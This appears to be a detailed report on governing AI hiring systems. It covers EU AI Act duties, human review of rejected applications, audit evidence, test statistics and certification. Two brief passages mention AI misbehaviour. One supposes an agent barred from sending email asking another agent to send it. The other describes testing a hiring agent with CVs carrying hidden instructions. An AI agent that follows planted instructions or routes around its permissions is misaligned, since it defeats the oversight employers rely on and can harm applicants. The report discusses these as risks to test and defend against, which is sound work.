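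A head of product who has promised customers a new model by June has a strong motive to read an ambiguous test result as good news. The measure therefore bars the executive responsible for support and monitoring from also running research, product development or any other core business that could create the risk. However, it doesn't specify who prevails if that executive and the head of product disagree. Measure 8.2 also requires companies to give the people responsible for managing risk suitable staff, money, information and computing power, since a chief risk officer can contribute little without the resources to run tests.

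Small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler arrangement, in which one board member takes on the oversight and the board provides the assurance by reviewing the company's processes from time to time. This is realistic for a firm of 30 people, but it means the board partly checks its own oversight.

A company that follows these arrangements "as appropriate" for the risks is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard can provide. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but it binds only its signatories and cannot create a presumption of conformity.

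Measure 8.1 of the EU GPAI Code of Practice repeatedly uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", which companies could reasonably interpret differently. In October 2026, more than a year after the code was finished, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it needs the most clarification. The report interprets the measure using the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also notes where the code reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then sets out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

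The code calls for "suitable" executives to be responsible for the risk. Given the purpose of this requirement, "suitable" should mean able to delay a release or change a model. A company that gave the job to its head of communications would have filled in the table without achieving much. A checklist can make such evasions harder, but it can also encourage companies to focus on job titles rather than authority.

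### How duties get lost between companies

Changes to a system are a good test of how work is divided. Suppose the developer updates its language model and, as a side effect, the hiring software scores every application ten points lower. The 120 applications that scored from 50 to 59, which a recruiter used to read, would now score from 40 to 49, and the software would reject them all unread. The recruiter may not notice, because she would still have applications to read, namely those that used to score from 60 to 69.

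Nobody had clearly agreed to retest the hiring software after the model underneath it changed, though each company can reasonably defend what it did. The developer tested the new model on general tasks and found it better than the old one. The software company tested its product thoroughly before launch, and the employer followed the instructions.

Under the AI Act, the software company remains the provider and has to make sure that its product still complies. It can't test a change it doesn't know about, so its Article 25 agreement with the supplier should include notice of updates and ideally let the company stay on the old model until it has finished testing.

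The matrix assigns parts of this job to several companies. The model provider has someone approve updates that affect decisions such as hiring, the platform watches for a loss of fairness, and the customer monitors the output. This overlap helps if they all act. But much of the guidance is identical for every role, including the instruction to set checkpoints for high-impact decisions, and companies can easily neglect a task they all share. The text also has gaps. Under the first governance control, GRC-01, the guidelines for model providers contain only advice addressed to the other three roles. The best remedy in the matrix is the table of responsibilities under GRC-06, provided the companies fill it in together and agree on one responsible party for each task.

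### Can the stronger company push the work onto the weaker one?

A supplier can also deliberately shift work to its customers. The hiring software company could write in its instructions that a trained recruiter must read every rejection. At five minutes each, reading the 1,000 rejections in the earlier example would take about 83 hours, which removes most of the reason for buying the software. Many employers would skip the reading, and if an applicant later complained, the company would say that the employer had not followed the instructions.

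Article 9 of the AI Act ranks fixing the design above warning users, so a provider shouldn't use an instruction to cover a fault that it could have corrected. In general, a contract between the provider and the deployer can settle who does the work or who pays for a mistake, but it doesn't release the provider from its duties to the authorities. These limits depend on an authority examining the instructions critically, and an employer with no lawyers is unlikely to challenge them.

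Yoo is more optimistic about incentives. He argues that no company in the chain gains from a system that performs badly, and that the supplier of the final product bears the most liability, so it has a strong reason to reject poor components. He adds that companies must be able to verify their suppliers' claims unless they are willing to rely on trust, and that standards make this possible by defining what to verify.

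The liability argument works best when the harm is obvious. A carmaker whose automated vehicle hits a wall will hear about it the same day and will want to know which supplier's part failed. A nurse wrongly rejected by a hiring system usually learns only that she didn't get the job. If almost nobody sues, the final supplier faces little liability, however clearly the law assigns it. Hiring systems therefore need firmer rules about who tests what than products whose failures people can see.

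### What if there is no supplier to ask?

Some developers let anyone download their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A software company that builds on such a model may have no contract with the developer and nobody to call when something goes wrong. The developer can't recall or update the copies that people have already downloaded.

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must normally give documentation to companies that build on it, but models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they have systemic risk. Article 25's requirement of a written agreement still covers open-source general-purpose models, although it exempts other free and open-source components. It is hard to see how this requirement would work when a stranger downloads a model, because they typically accept a standard licence without negotiating.

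Open weights also remove part of the original difficulty. The software company can retrain the model to read the nursing college's template itself, instead of waiting what might be months for a commercial developer to do it. It can also test the model for as long as it likes, and unannounced updates are no longer a problem because the model changes only when the company changes it.

The software company is still the provider, and Article 16 applies even if a supplier doesn't respond to its questions. In practice, the company may lack the information or skills to carry out its duties. If it can't find out what data the model was trained on, it has to make up for this with more testing of its own. If it can't afford that testing, it should choose a different model.

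## What do practitioners do to put an objective into a running system?

Once an employer knows which controls it is responsible for, its staff have to implement them through system settings, screens and staff time. Suppose the employer receives 20,000 applications a year and has bought a system that ranks the applicants for each vacancy. Over the year it invites the top 2,000 to interview and rejects the other 18,000. (All figures for this employer are invented.) The control objective is still that a competent person can find and reverse a wrong rejection before it reaches the applicant.

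### Before anyone touches the settings

The recruitment team starts by writing down which vacancies the system is for, at what stage they will use it, and how its ranking will affect applicants. Employers often get the last point wrong. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their tools only supported human decisions, but according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, many were probably letting the tools decide.

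Under the test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A manager who clicks "reject" for everyone below the line, without considering whether the ranking was right, fails this test. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, UK law has allowed such automated decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards and a right to challenge them. So a British employer can either have a person consider every applicant or treat some rejections as automated and offer those applicants the safeguards, but it has to know which it is doing.

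The team also separates the ranking from any fixed rules. Many employers first ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The ICO doesn't count the result as an automated decision, because the software applies a rule without evaluating the person. But a nurse who ticks the wrong box is still rejected, so the employer may want a way to correct those rejections too.

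Next, somebody has to read the supplier's instructions and test results, which may contain little information. *AI in recruitment*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons' account of the ICO's 2024 audit of companies that make AI recruitment tools, mentions a supplier that claimed only that its accuracy was "at least better than random". A system that picked the better of two applicants 51 times out of 100 would meet that claim.

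If the documents lack detail, the employer can ask for more. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* suggests asking which demographic groups the supplier trained the model on, whether it has found any bias, and what fairness tests it has run. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to get the supplier's audit report, look for gaps that matter to their use, and track whether the supplier fixes them. For instance, an employer that recruits nurses might find that the supplier tested its product only on applications for graduate schemes in banking.

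The team then chooses its controls, and explains the choice in the Statement of Applicability if it follows ISO/IEC 42001. In this example it picks four. A recruiter reads the rejected applications closest to the cut-off before the rejections go out. Another reads a small random sample of the other rejections, since the system may have ranked a good application near the bottom. Rejected applicants can ask for a person to review the decision, and a manager can stop the system.

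### How many applications should a person read?

The team runs a trial on last year's rejections to decide how large the second reading should be. Experienced recruiters read random samples from different parts of the ranking. They judge that 8% of the 2,000 rejections nearest the cut-off were wrong, and 2% of the next 3,000. A full reading takes six minutes.

**Invented numbers**

| Rejections to read | Reading time | Wrong rejections found | Time per wrong rejection found |
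|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest 2,000 (10% of all applications) | 200 hours | 160 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 3,000 more (making 25%) | 300 more hours | 60 more | 5 hours |

The table's figures are based on the assumption that readers catch every error. Under that assumption, finding a wrong rejection takes four times as much work in the wider band as it does near the cut-off.

Whether five hours is too much depends on the employer. A hospital that is short of nurses might gladly pay for five hours of reading to find one. A shop with many equally good applicants for each job gains little by swapping one for another, so it may prefer to stop at 10%, although the applicant loses just as much in both cases. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the employer choose the percentage but requires it to justify its controls, and the supplier's default setting of 10% would be a poor justification.

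Assuming that readers are perfect can change the decision as well as the totals. Suppose readers catch half of the errors at six minutes per application and 90% at fifteen minutes. With 500 hours, the employer could read 5,000 applications quickly and find 110 wrong rejections, or read the nearest 2,000 slowly and find 144. So the team should measure what share of errors its recruiters catch before giving them more applications to read.

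Even with the wider band, 13,000 candidates are rejected without anyone reading their applications. The ICO expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, "not just those who score highly", or to provide the legal safeguards for automated decisions. A British employer that chose the 25% band would therefore have to tell those candidates how it reached its decision and let them contest it.

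The employer could also read every rejected application. At six minutes each, 18,000 rejections would take 1,800 hours, or roughly one recruiter's working year. The employer may have bought the system to save that salary, but it can't claim that reading them all is impossible.

### Building the controls into the software

The systems manager now configures the software. The settings below are one possible version for the 10% band.

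**Author's illustration**

| Part of the system | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only the systems manager can change the cut-off or the band, and the head of recruitment has to agree | A recruiter can't shrink the band on a busy day |
| Review queue | The system holds each rejection until a reader has decided, with at most 40 readings per reader per day | Reading never takes more than four hours of anyone's day |
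| Reader's screen | The reader records a first opinion before the rank appears | The rank can't influence that opinion |
| Log | Rank, model version, settings in force, reader, decision, reason and time spent | Someone can later reconstruct what happened |
| Escalation | The head of recruitment investigates if readers reverse fewer than 6 or more than 30 of any 200 rejections | The trial suggests about 16, so a large difference needs explaining |

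Small choices, such as whether to set a time limit, can undo this control. Many queues have one, after which the software proceeds without an answer. If this queue released rejections after five days, they would go out without a second reading in the busiest weeks, when tired recruiters and rushed managers most need it. Without a time limit, applicants wait longer for bad news, but that is usually better than skipping the second reading.

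The manager should also decide what information to hide from readers. The ICO met employers that had shown hiring managers only relevant information and switched off functions that nobody had checked for risks. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters do not see candidates' names, photos, dates of birth or gender when they search.

The team then saves a dated copy of the whole configuration. NIST's January outline extends this "baseline" beyond ordinary IT settings to the model, its software libraries and the way data reach it. When an applicant complains in June about a rejection in March, the employer needs to know which model ranked her and what the cut-off was.

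### Testing it, and training the readers

The team tests the system on a copy before it handles real applicants. They plant wrong rejections among old applications and count how many the readers catch. They also check that a rejection waits for a reader, that a former recruiter's password no longer works, and that the stop button stops everything, including queued emails.

The test copy needs checking too. AI laboratories traced some of their security incidents in 2026 to test environments they had misconfigured. In the hiring example, a test copy still connected to the real mail server could send hundreds of people rejections for jobs they had applied for the year before.

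Recruiters need to know when to overrule the ranking as well as how. In a European Commission experiment described below, human resources and banking staff asked for better guidance on when to overrule. A usable rule might be to reverse a rejection if the recruiter would have invited the person without seeing the rank. The same staff said that when fairness and their company's interests conflicted, they put the company first. A recruiter who believes her manager wants fewer interviews will therefore probably reverse fewer rejections, whatever her training. The manager should tell her that reversals are part of her job, and shouldn't judge her on how quickly she clears the queue.

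For every rejection, the reader enters a decision and a reason. A reason such as "No nursing registration, which the advertisement requires" can be checked, and the reader has to open the file to write it. "Agree with ranking" is useless because it would fit any application. If each reason takes 30 seconds to write, the employer spends about 17 more hours a year on the whole band.

### Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

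Experiments give reasons for doubt. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five applicants. Four had similar qualifications. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Participants did one round alone and three with recommendations from a simulated AI, for a total of 1,526 usable rounds.

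People chose white and other applicants at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the simulated AI recommended only white applicants for well-paid jobs, or only the others, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. When the bias was milder, based on how real language models had ranked CVs, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. In some conditions, even participants who thought the recommendations were poor moved towards them.

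These participants came from an online panel, were not chosen for their experience in recruitment, and had less than a minute per CV. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so following the AI was never an obvious mistake in any one round. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about whether people catch gross errors, such as a CV that the software has misread. But it shows a problem that more careful reading wouldn't fix. A recruiter who picks the system's preference from two good applicants has done nothing visibly wrong, and the bias appears only when somebody adds up hundreds of such choices.

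Professionals did no better in the Commission's experiment. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much each characteristic had counted. They were still just as likely to follow its advice as people with the fairer AI. Employers should therefore expect little from an on-screen warning.

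Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex's recruiters had worked on over 27 months. For each job, software recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could use the list or ignore it. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so that 1 means parity:

| Candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
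|---|---|
| The software's top choices, in jobs where the recruiter used the list | 0.710 |
| Those the recruiter contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| Everyone the recruiter contacted, including people found by searching | 0.854 |
| Everyone contacted in jobs where the recruiter ignored the list | 0.813 |

The recruiters corrected part of the software's imbalance, and did best when they used the list and then searched for more people themselves. The comparison is limited because recruiters chose when to use the list, so those jobs may have differed from the rest. The ratio also measures only the balance between men and women, not whether the right people got a call. In addition, Kaya works for Jobindex.

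The difference in tasks may explain some of the gap between Jobindex and the experiments. Jobindex's recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job and were looking for people to contact. A second reader who approves rejections has no such goal and can finish fastest by agreeing. The employer could likewise present the band as a search: "Here are 40 applicants whom the system turned down. Which of them should we interview?" Nobody has shown that this wording works better, but the employer could easily test both versions with planted errors.

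In ordinary offices, approval can become routine without anyone intending it. The ICO describes a manager whose tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as fully automated, even though she clicks the button each time. Because she does give the greens real attention, an employer can meet the oversight objective for the people it hires while failing to meet it for those it rejects.

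### Monitoring, and starting again after an update

The most useful number to watch is the reversal rate, which is how often reviewers overrule the tool. The ICO found an employer whose tool gave candidates traffic-light scores and whose policy was that a red score did not rule anyone out. The employer didn't track how often reviewers offered jobs to people with red scores, so it couldn't tell whether they followed the policy.

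If the readers in the example reverse 8% of rejections in January and 1% in June, the system may have improved, or the readers may have stopped reading the applications. The random sample helps show which, because different recruiters check it. At 25 applications a month, this takes 30 hours a year. The team also compares interview rates between groups, which is the only way to notice bias that individual readers can't see. Several employers told the ICO that they already did something similar, with dashboards or monthly bias reviews.

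Then the supplier updates the model. NIST warns in its outline that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive system behaves, and asks organisations to analyse the effects on the model's behaviour as well as on security. One advantage of a ranking is that an update that lowers every score equally leaves the order and the band unchanged. But if the update changes the order, different people get the interviews, and the totals can still look normal.

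The team therefore keeps 500 old applications and runs them through both versions. Suppose each version would invite 50 people, but 12 of the 50 are different. Recruiters then read the 24 applications that only one version would invite, without knowing which version chose which, and this takes less than two and a half hours. If the 12 applicants whom only the old version would invite are stronger, or mostly come from the same nursing college, the employer asks the supplier to let it stay on the old version. If the employer accepts the new version, it has to repeat the trial that produced the 8% and the 2%, because it used those figures to choose the size of the band.

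Some systems change because of the employer's own decisions. In NIST's recruitment example, the organisation updates the model after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. Such a model learns only from people who got an interview, so it can't learn from wrongly rejecting a good applicant unless a second reader selects that applicant for interview. This gives the employer another reason to read some applications from far down the ranking.

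### Settings nobody chose, and documents nobody updated

Software arrives with a default for every setting. An employer that never reviews the defaults in effect lets the supplier choose the cut-off, the size of the band and the functions that recruiters can use, even though the supplier knows nothing about the vacancies. Employers seldom publish their settings, so there is little public evidence of how often this happens in recruitment. The risk from unneeded functions is better documented. A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment*, another law firm's summary of the 2024 audit, reports that certain features in the tools could lead to discrimination by the recruiters who used them.

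One remedy is for the team to write down a reason for each setting before launch and switch off any function it can't think of a reason for. This takes an afternoon for most products, and it produces the list of configuration choices that the Cloud Security Alliance wants customers to keep for the AI services they use.

Documents can become outdated, and they can also be wrong from the start. The ICO's *Key findings* report that many employers did not think their tools were making automated decisions, so their privacy notices did not fully inform applicants about these decisions. Some employers had not completed a data protection impact assessment, the analysis of risks to people that an employer should do before using their data. Many of the assessments that the ICO read lacked required content.

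In the example, the systems manager might cut the band to 5% to get through a busy September while the written procedure still says that a recruiter reads the nearest 10%. An applicant who complained would then receive a description of a control that did not apply to her. The systems manager can prevent this by adding a field to the change form for listing the documents that mention the setting, and by keeping the form open until someone has corrected them, a tedious job that usually falls to a person with more urgent work.

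### When the system can act

An agent that emails applicants and books interviews needs two further kinds of setting: what it may touch, and which of its actions have to wait for a person. For the hiring agent, the employer might choose these:

**Author's illustration**

| Action | Setting |
|---|---|
| Read applications for the open vacancy | Allowed |
| Book an interview in a free slot | Allowed and logged |
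| Send a rejection | Waits for a recruiter's approval |
| Delete an application, or change the cut-off | Blocked |

The agent may make bookings on its own because a recruiter can cancel a mistaken one with an apology. Rejections need a person's approval because they are hard to take back once the applicant has accepted another job. The agent never needs to delete applications, so there is no reason to let it request approval to do so. The design of the approval screen matters as much as the rule, because a single button that approves 300 rejections at once would reproduce the ICO's red pile.

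The hiring agent's access to applications should end when the employer fills the vacancy, so a person or a program has to detect when that happens. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* treat single agents and groups of agents separately. Groups are harder to configure, because an agent that can't send email may be able to ask another agent to send it.

### How many organisations have such controls in operation?

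Surveys suggest far more organisations have written policies than have working controls. In a survey on AI governance by OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, and the publisher ISMG, 15% of organisations had a central framework fully in operation, according to PPC Land's *Most companies run GenAI, almost none can control it, report finds*. Another 40% had defined one but did not run it systematically, 30% left governance to individual business units, and 15% had nothing formal.

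Other surveys found similar results, though they asked about different things. In a survey by the software vendor Optro, about half of organisations had AI usage policies, but only 21% tested for bias and fairness. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), from the IT auditors' professional body ISACA, covers a much simpler control, a rule that staff must disclose when AI has helped to produce their work. Of the respondents, 18% said their organisation had such a rule and enforced it, and another 20% said theirs enforced it inconsistently. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) also found that many companies publish AI strategies, but that it is less clear how they put them into practice.

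OneTrust and Optro both benefit if companies believe their own governance is inadequate, so the exact percentages they report deserve some suspicion. But ISACA and the AI Company Data Initiative describe a similar gap, and so does the ICO, which looked at employers' evidence as well as their answers.

In a survey by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, 95% of organisations did not let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review, but only one in five had tested a plan for responding to an AI failure, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. In recruitment, estimates of how often human review is skipped vary widely. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Resume Builder in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The ICO cites a more recent survey by Zinc, a background-checking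 company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

All these numbers are self-reported, and the ICO's work shows why that is a particular problem for human review. Most of the employers it spoke to would have sincerely told a surveyor that a person makes the decision. The 95% therefore probably includes many organisations where somebody clicks "approve" without reading. A surveyor would learn more by asking how many of the system's decisions reviewers reversed last month. An organisation that can't answer probably isn't checking whether its reviewers make any difference.

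## What evidence must be shown, and who checks it?

Different kinds of evidence about a control can prove different things, and companies tend to offer the kind that is easiest to produce. An employer that knows how many rejections its recruiters reversed last month has better evidence than one with only a written policy, but it still doesn't know how many wrong rejections they missed.

### What each kind of evidence proves

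In the applicant-ranking example, recruiters give a second reading to the 2,000 rejections nearest the cut-off. The employer could try to prove four things about this control, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | A written procedure for the second reading | Nobody set up the review queue |
| The control is installed | A dated copy of the settings, which hold these rejections for a reader | Recruiters approve them unread |
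| The control operates | Logs of who read each application, for how long, and the reason for each decision | Recruiters read carefully but agree with the system's mistakes |
| The objective is met | A trial in which recruiters caught most of the wrong rejections that testers had planted, and a random sample of other rejections | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones |

Each claim usually takes more work to support than the one above it. An assessor can read a procedure in ten minutes, but a trial with planted errors takes days of recruiters' time. The employer still needs the weaker kinds of evidence, because even if recruiters do well in a trial in May, only the logs can show whether they were still reading applications in August.

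ISO/IEC 42001 sits towards the top of the table, since most of its reference controls call for documentation. Certification auditors may ask for more. Drawing on his work at the audit firm Schellman, Gierl (2026) explains in *ISO 42001* that auditors want not only a policy on human oversight but also logs, escalation records and proof that the company has trained its staff to overrule the system. He adds that providers often cannot produce a documented bias analysis or records of where their training data came from.

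Gierl lists human oversight as a numbered control, but the standard's annex has no control of that name. The demand for override records may therefore come more from auditors' habits than from the standard, and another audit firm could accept less evidence.

### How an assessor gathers it

SP 800-53A, the companion to NIST's catalogue of security controls, tells assessors how to check those controls. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), NIST's announcement of a draft of the current edition, says assessors should determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". These three criteria correspond to the last three claims in the table. CSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes the final edition as a way to verify that controls meet their stated control objectives.

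Assessors have three methods: examine, interview and test. They can apply each at a basic, focused or comprehensive level, which determines how deeply they look and how much they cover. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* explains these levels for a set of worked examples that go with older editions. For the second reader, the methods might look like this:

**Author's illustration**

| Method | Basic | Comprehensive |
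|---|---|---|
| Examine | Read the procedure for obvious gaps and look at a representative sample of log entries | Analyse the procedure in detail, take a much larger sample and investigate anything odd |
| Interview | Ask a recruiter how she reviews rejections | Question several recruiters at length about particular decisions |
| Test | Check that the system holds a few trial rejections | Plant several hundred wrong rejections and count how many the recruiters catch |

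The methods catch different problems. A log might show that a recruiter had each file open for six minutes, but only an interview would reveal that she was answering email for five of them. The order of the checks also matters. NIST's examples point assessors to "precursor" controls that they should check first. In this case, they should find out who can edit the log before they rely on it.

NIST doesn't expect an organisation to use every method on every control. The organisation decides how much effort an assessment needs, so two reports that cite SP 800-53A may have involved very different amounts of work. Anyone relying on such a report should check the assessment's depth and coverage before accepting its conclusion.

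prEN 18228, the draft European standard on risk management, puts the evidence in the provider's risk management file. One document in that file is the test plan, which CEN-CENELEC define as a detailed description of the test objectives and of the means and schedule for achieving them. Between them, the draft's clauses on testing, risk control and information after sale cover all four claims.

"Verification" here means only confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils "specified requirements". If the software company specified only that the system must hold rejections for a reader, it could verify this without learning whether readers catch any mistakes. That question belongs to the evaluation of the remaining risk, where the provider applies its own criteria. Under the draft, a test report "may contain statistical analysis", so a provider could presumably report a success rate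 without saying how uncertain it is. The wording could still change before publication, which the CEN-CENELEC catalogue lists for 30 March 2027.

Proof that a control operates depends on what the system records. If the software never recorded how long a reader had a file open, for example, an assessor cannot recover that information a year later. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part covers logging, went out for comment on 28 May 2026.

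### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the software company wants to show that its system almost never sends a rejection before a recruiter has decided. It runs 100 trial rejections, and the system holds all of them. A system that failed 2% of the time would still pass all 100 trials about 13% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero.

If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly find the value of *p* at which this chance is 5% and call it the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At any higher failure rate, the chance of a clean run would be below 5%. For small failure rates, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 clean trials, the company can claim a failure rate below about 3%.

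| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per year at that rate, with 18,000 rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 180 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 18 |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. This hardly matters for an automatic hold, which a computer can test 2,995 times overnight. But if a recruiter had to spend six minutes reading an application for each trial, 299 trials would take about 30 hours and 2,995 would take about 300.

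If the system fails once, the company needs 473 trials instead of 299 to rule out a 1% failure rate. A standard that requires 299 trials with no failures therefore saves testing time, but it rejects some good systems by chance. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the limit, will fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. The same system would pass a test of 473 trials with one permitted failure 92% of the time.

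A bad product can also pass by luck, particularly if the company can repeat the test. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 trials. If the company ran the whole test up to 14 times, it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once, and could then put only that run in its file. Assessors therefore have good reason to ask for the test plan and the records of every run.

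The same uncertainty applies to targets for people. Suppose a standard requires recruiters to catch at least 90% of planted errors, and they catch 270 out of 300. That is exactly 90%, but their true rate could easily be 87%. They would have to catch about 279 to show with the usual 95% confidence that their true rate is at least 90%.

### What the numbers leave out

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will handle in use. If all 299 test applications follow the same template, the company has learned very little about how the system handles the two-column template from the nursing college, and testing more applications from the same narrow source wouldn't help.

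Attackers deliberately use inputs unlike those tested. A company might send its hiring agent 299 CVs with hidden instructions and find that none of them works. This rules out a success rate of 1% or more for attacks like those in the test, but a real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works and then use it every time. Security testing therefore needs people who actively search for weaknesses, as well as a count of passes.

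An update weakens the evidence too, because the trials were run on software the employer no longer uses. The old results are still somewhat informative if the change was small, but it is hard to judge the size of a change to a machine learning model from its description. Repeating the tests is safest. If the supplier updated its model every month and each round took 300 hours of reading, the employer would need about two full-time recruiters just for testing. In practice, it would have to accept a weaker claim, rely more on automatic tests, or install fewer updates.

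For the same reason, a test report should name the version it covers. If the report dates from March and the model from September, the assessor should ask what changed in between.

### Who looks at the evidence?

| Checker | What it examines | Who pays | What it can do about a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | Its own quality system and technical documentation | The provider | Correct the system or keep it off the market |
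| A certifier | An organisation's management system | The organisation | Refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate |
| An EU notified body | The provider's quality system and the documentation of a particular AI system | The provider | Refuse or withdraw a certificate that the provider needs in order to sell |
| A regulator | Whatever it decides to investigate | The public | Order corrections, remove the system from the market and impose fines |

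For most sensitive uses, including hiring, the EU AI Act has the software provider check its own compliance. Under Article 43, the provider checks that its quality system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and keeps the documents for ten years. No outsider has to see any of this before the first employer buys the software, whether or not a harmonised standard exists.

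The amount of evidence is also partly up to the provider. Under Article 17, the quality system should be proportionate to the size of the organisation. But Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft quality management standard had no specific requirements based on company size, so a firm of ten people has to judge for itself how much evidence is enough.

The provider knows its system best, and outside assessors with the right skills are scarce. Signing the declaration also creates a risk for the provider, because a regulator can later ask for the supporting file. But this risk deters a careless provider only if it thinks a regulator will ask for the file.

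A notified body is an outside organisation, often a private company, that an EU member state has designated to assess products. The provider of a biometric system can do its own assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must use a notified body. At the end of 2026, the only harmonised standard under the Act was the one on quality management, so if the duties began today, a company selling face recognition would need a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices generally goes through the assessment the product already needs.

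Notified bodies can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run their own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. They may also get access to the trained model if other ways of verifying the system are insufficient. A certificate for a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses lasts up to four years, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial, so a company can avoid repeated assessments by describing its future updates as broadly as the notified body allows.

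Regulators usually check a system last, after a complaint or an accident. They can demand documentation, data and, in limited circumstances, source code. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Unlike the other outside checkers, regulators don't depend on the provider for income, but they can examine only a tiny fraction of the systems on sale.

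### What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate say?

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for companies that sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds requirements on AI to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. For example, it covers what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, can check a certifier against these rules. A certifier can operate without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's.

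Under the general rules, the first audit has two stages. Auditors start by reviewing mainly the documents and the organisation's readiness, then look at how the system works in practice. They return at least once a year and carry out a full renewal audit every three years. They work from samples, so they might check 30 reversed rejections out of several hundred.

The resulting certificate states that the organisation's management system, within a stated scope, conformed to the standard at the time of the audit. If the software company's certificate covers "development and support of recruitment software", an employer can infer something useful, especially about a young company: that it has a process for assessing risks, has justified its choice of controls, and corrects problems that audits uncover.

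The certificate does not certify the software. It doesn't include an error rate or a model version, and it doesn't establish that the company's limit for wrong rejections was strict enough. If the scope covers only the London office and a team in Warsaw trains the model, the certificate may not cover the most important work. Before buying, the employer should ask for the scope, the Statement of Applicability and test results for the version it will use.

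### American moves towards outside checks

Illinois has gone furthest towards making outside audits compulsory, but only for developers of the most powerful models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and at least one model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

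The law covers catastrophes, such as an AI model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

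The developer writes the framework and sets its capability thresholds, so a company with a lenient framework could get a more favorable report than one that narrowly missed its own demanding target. Readers can at least compare the published frameworks.

The Illinois General Assembly tried to protect the auditor's independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality permits.

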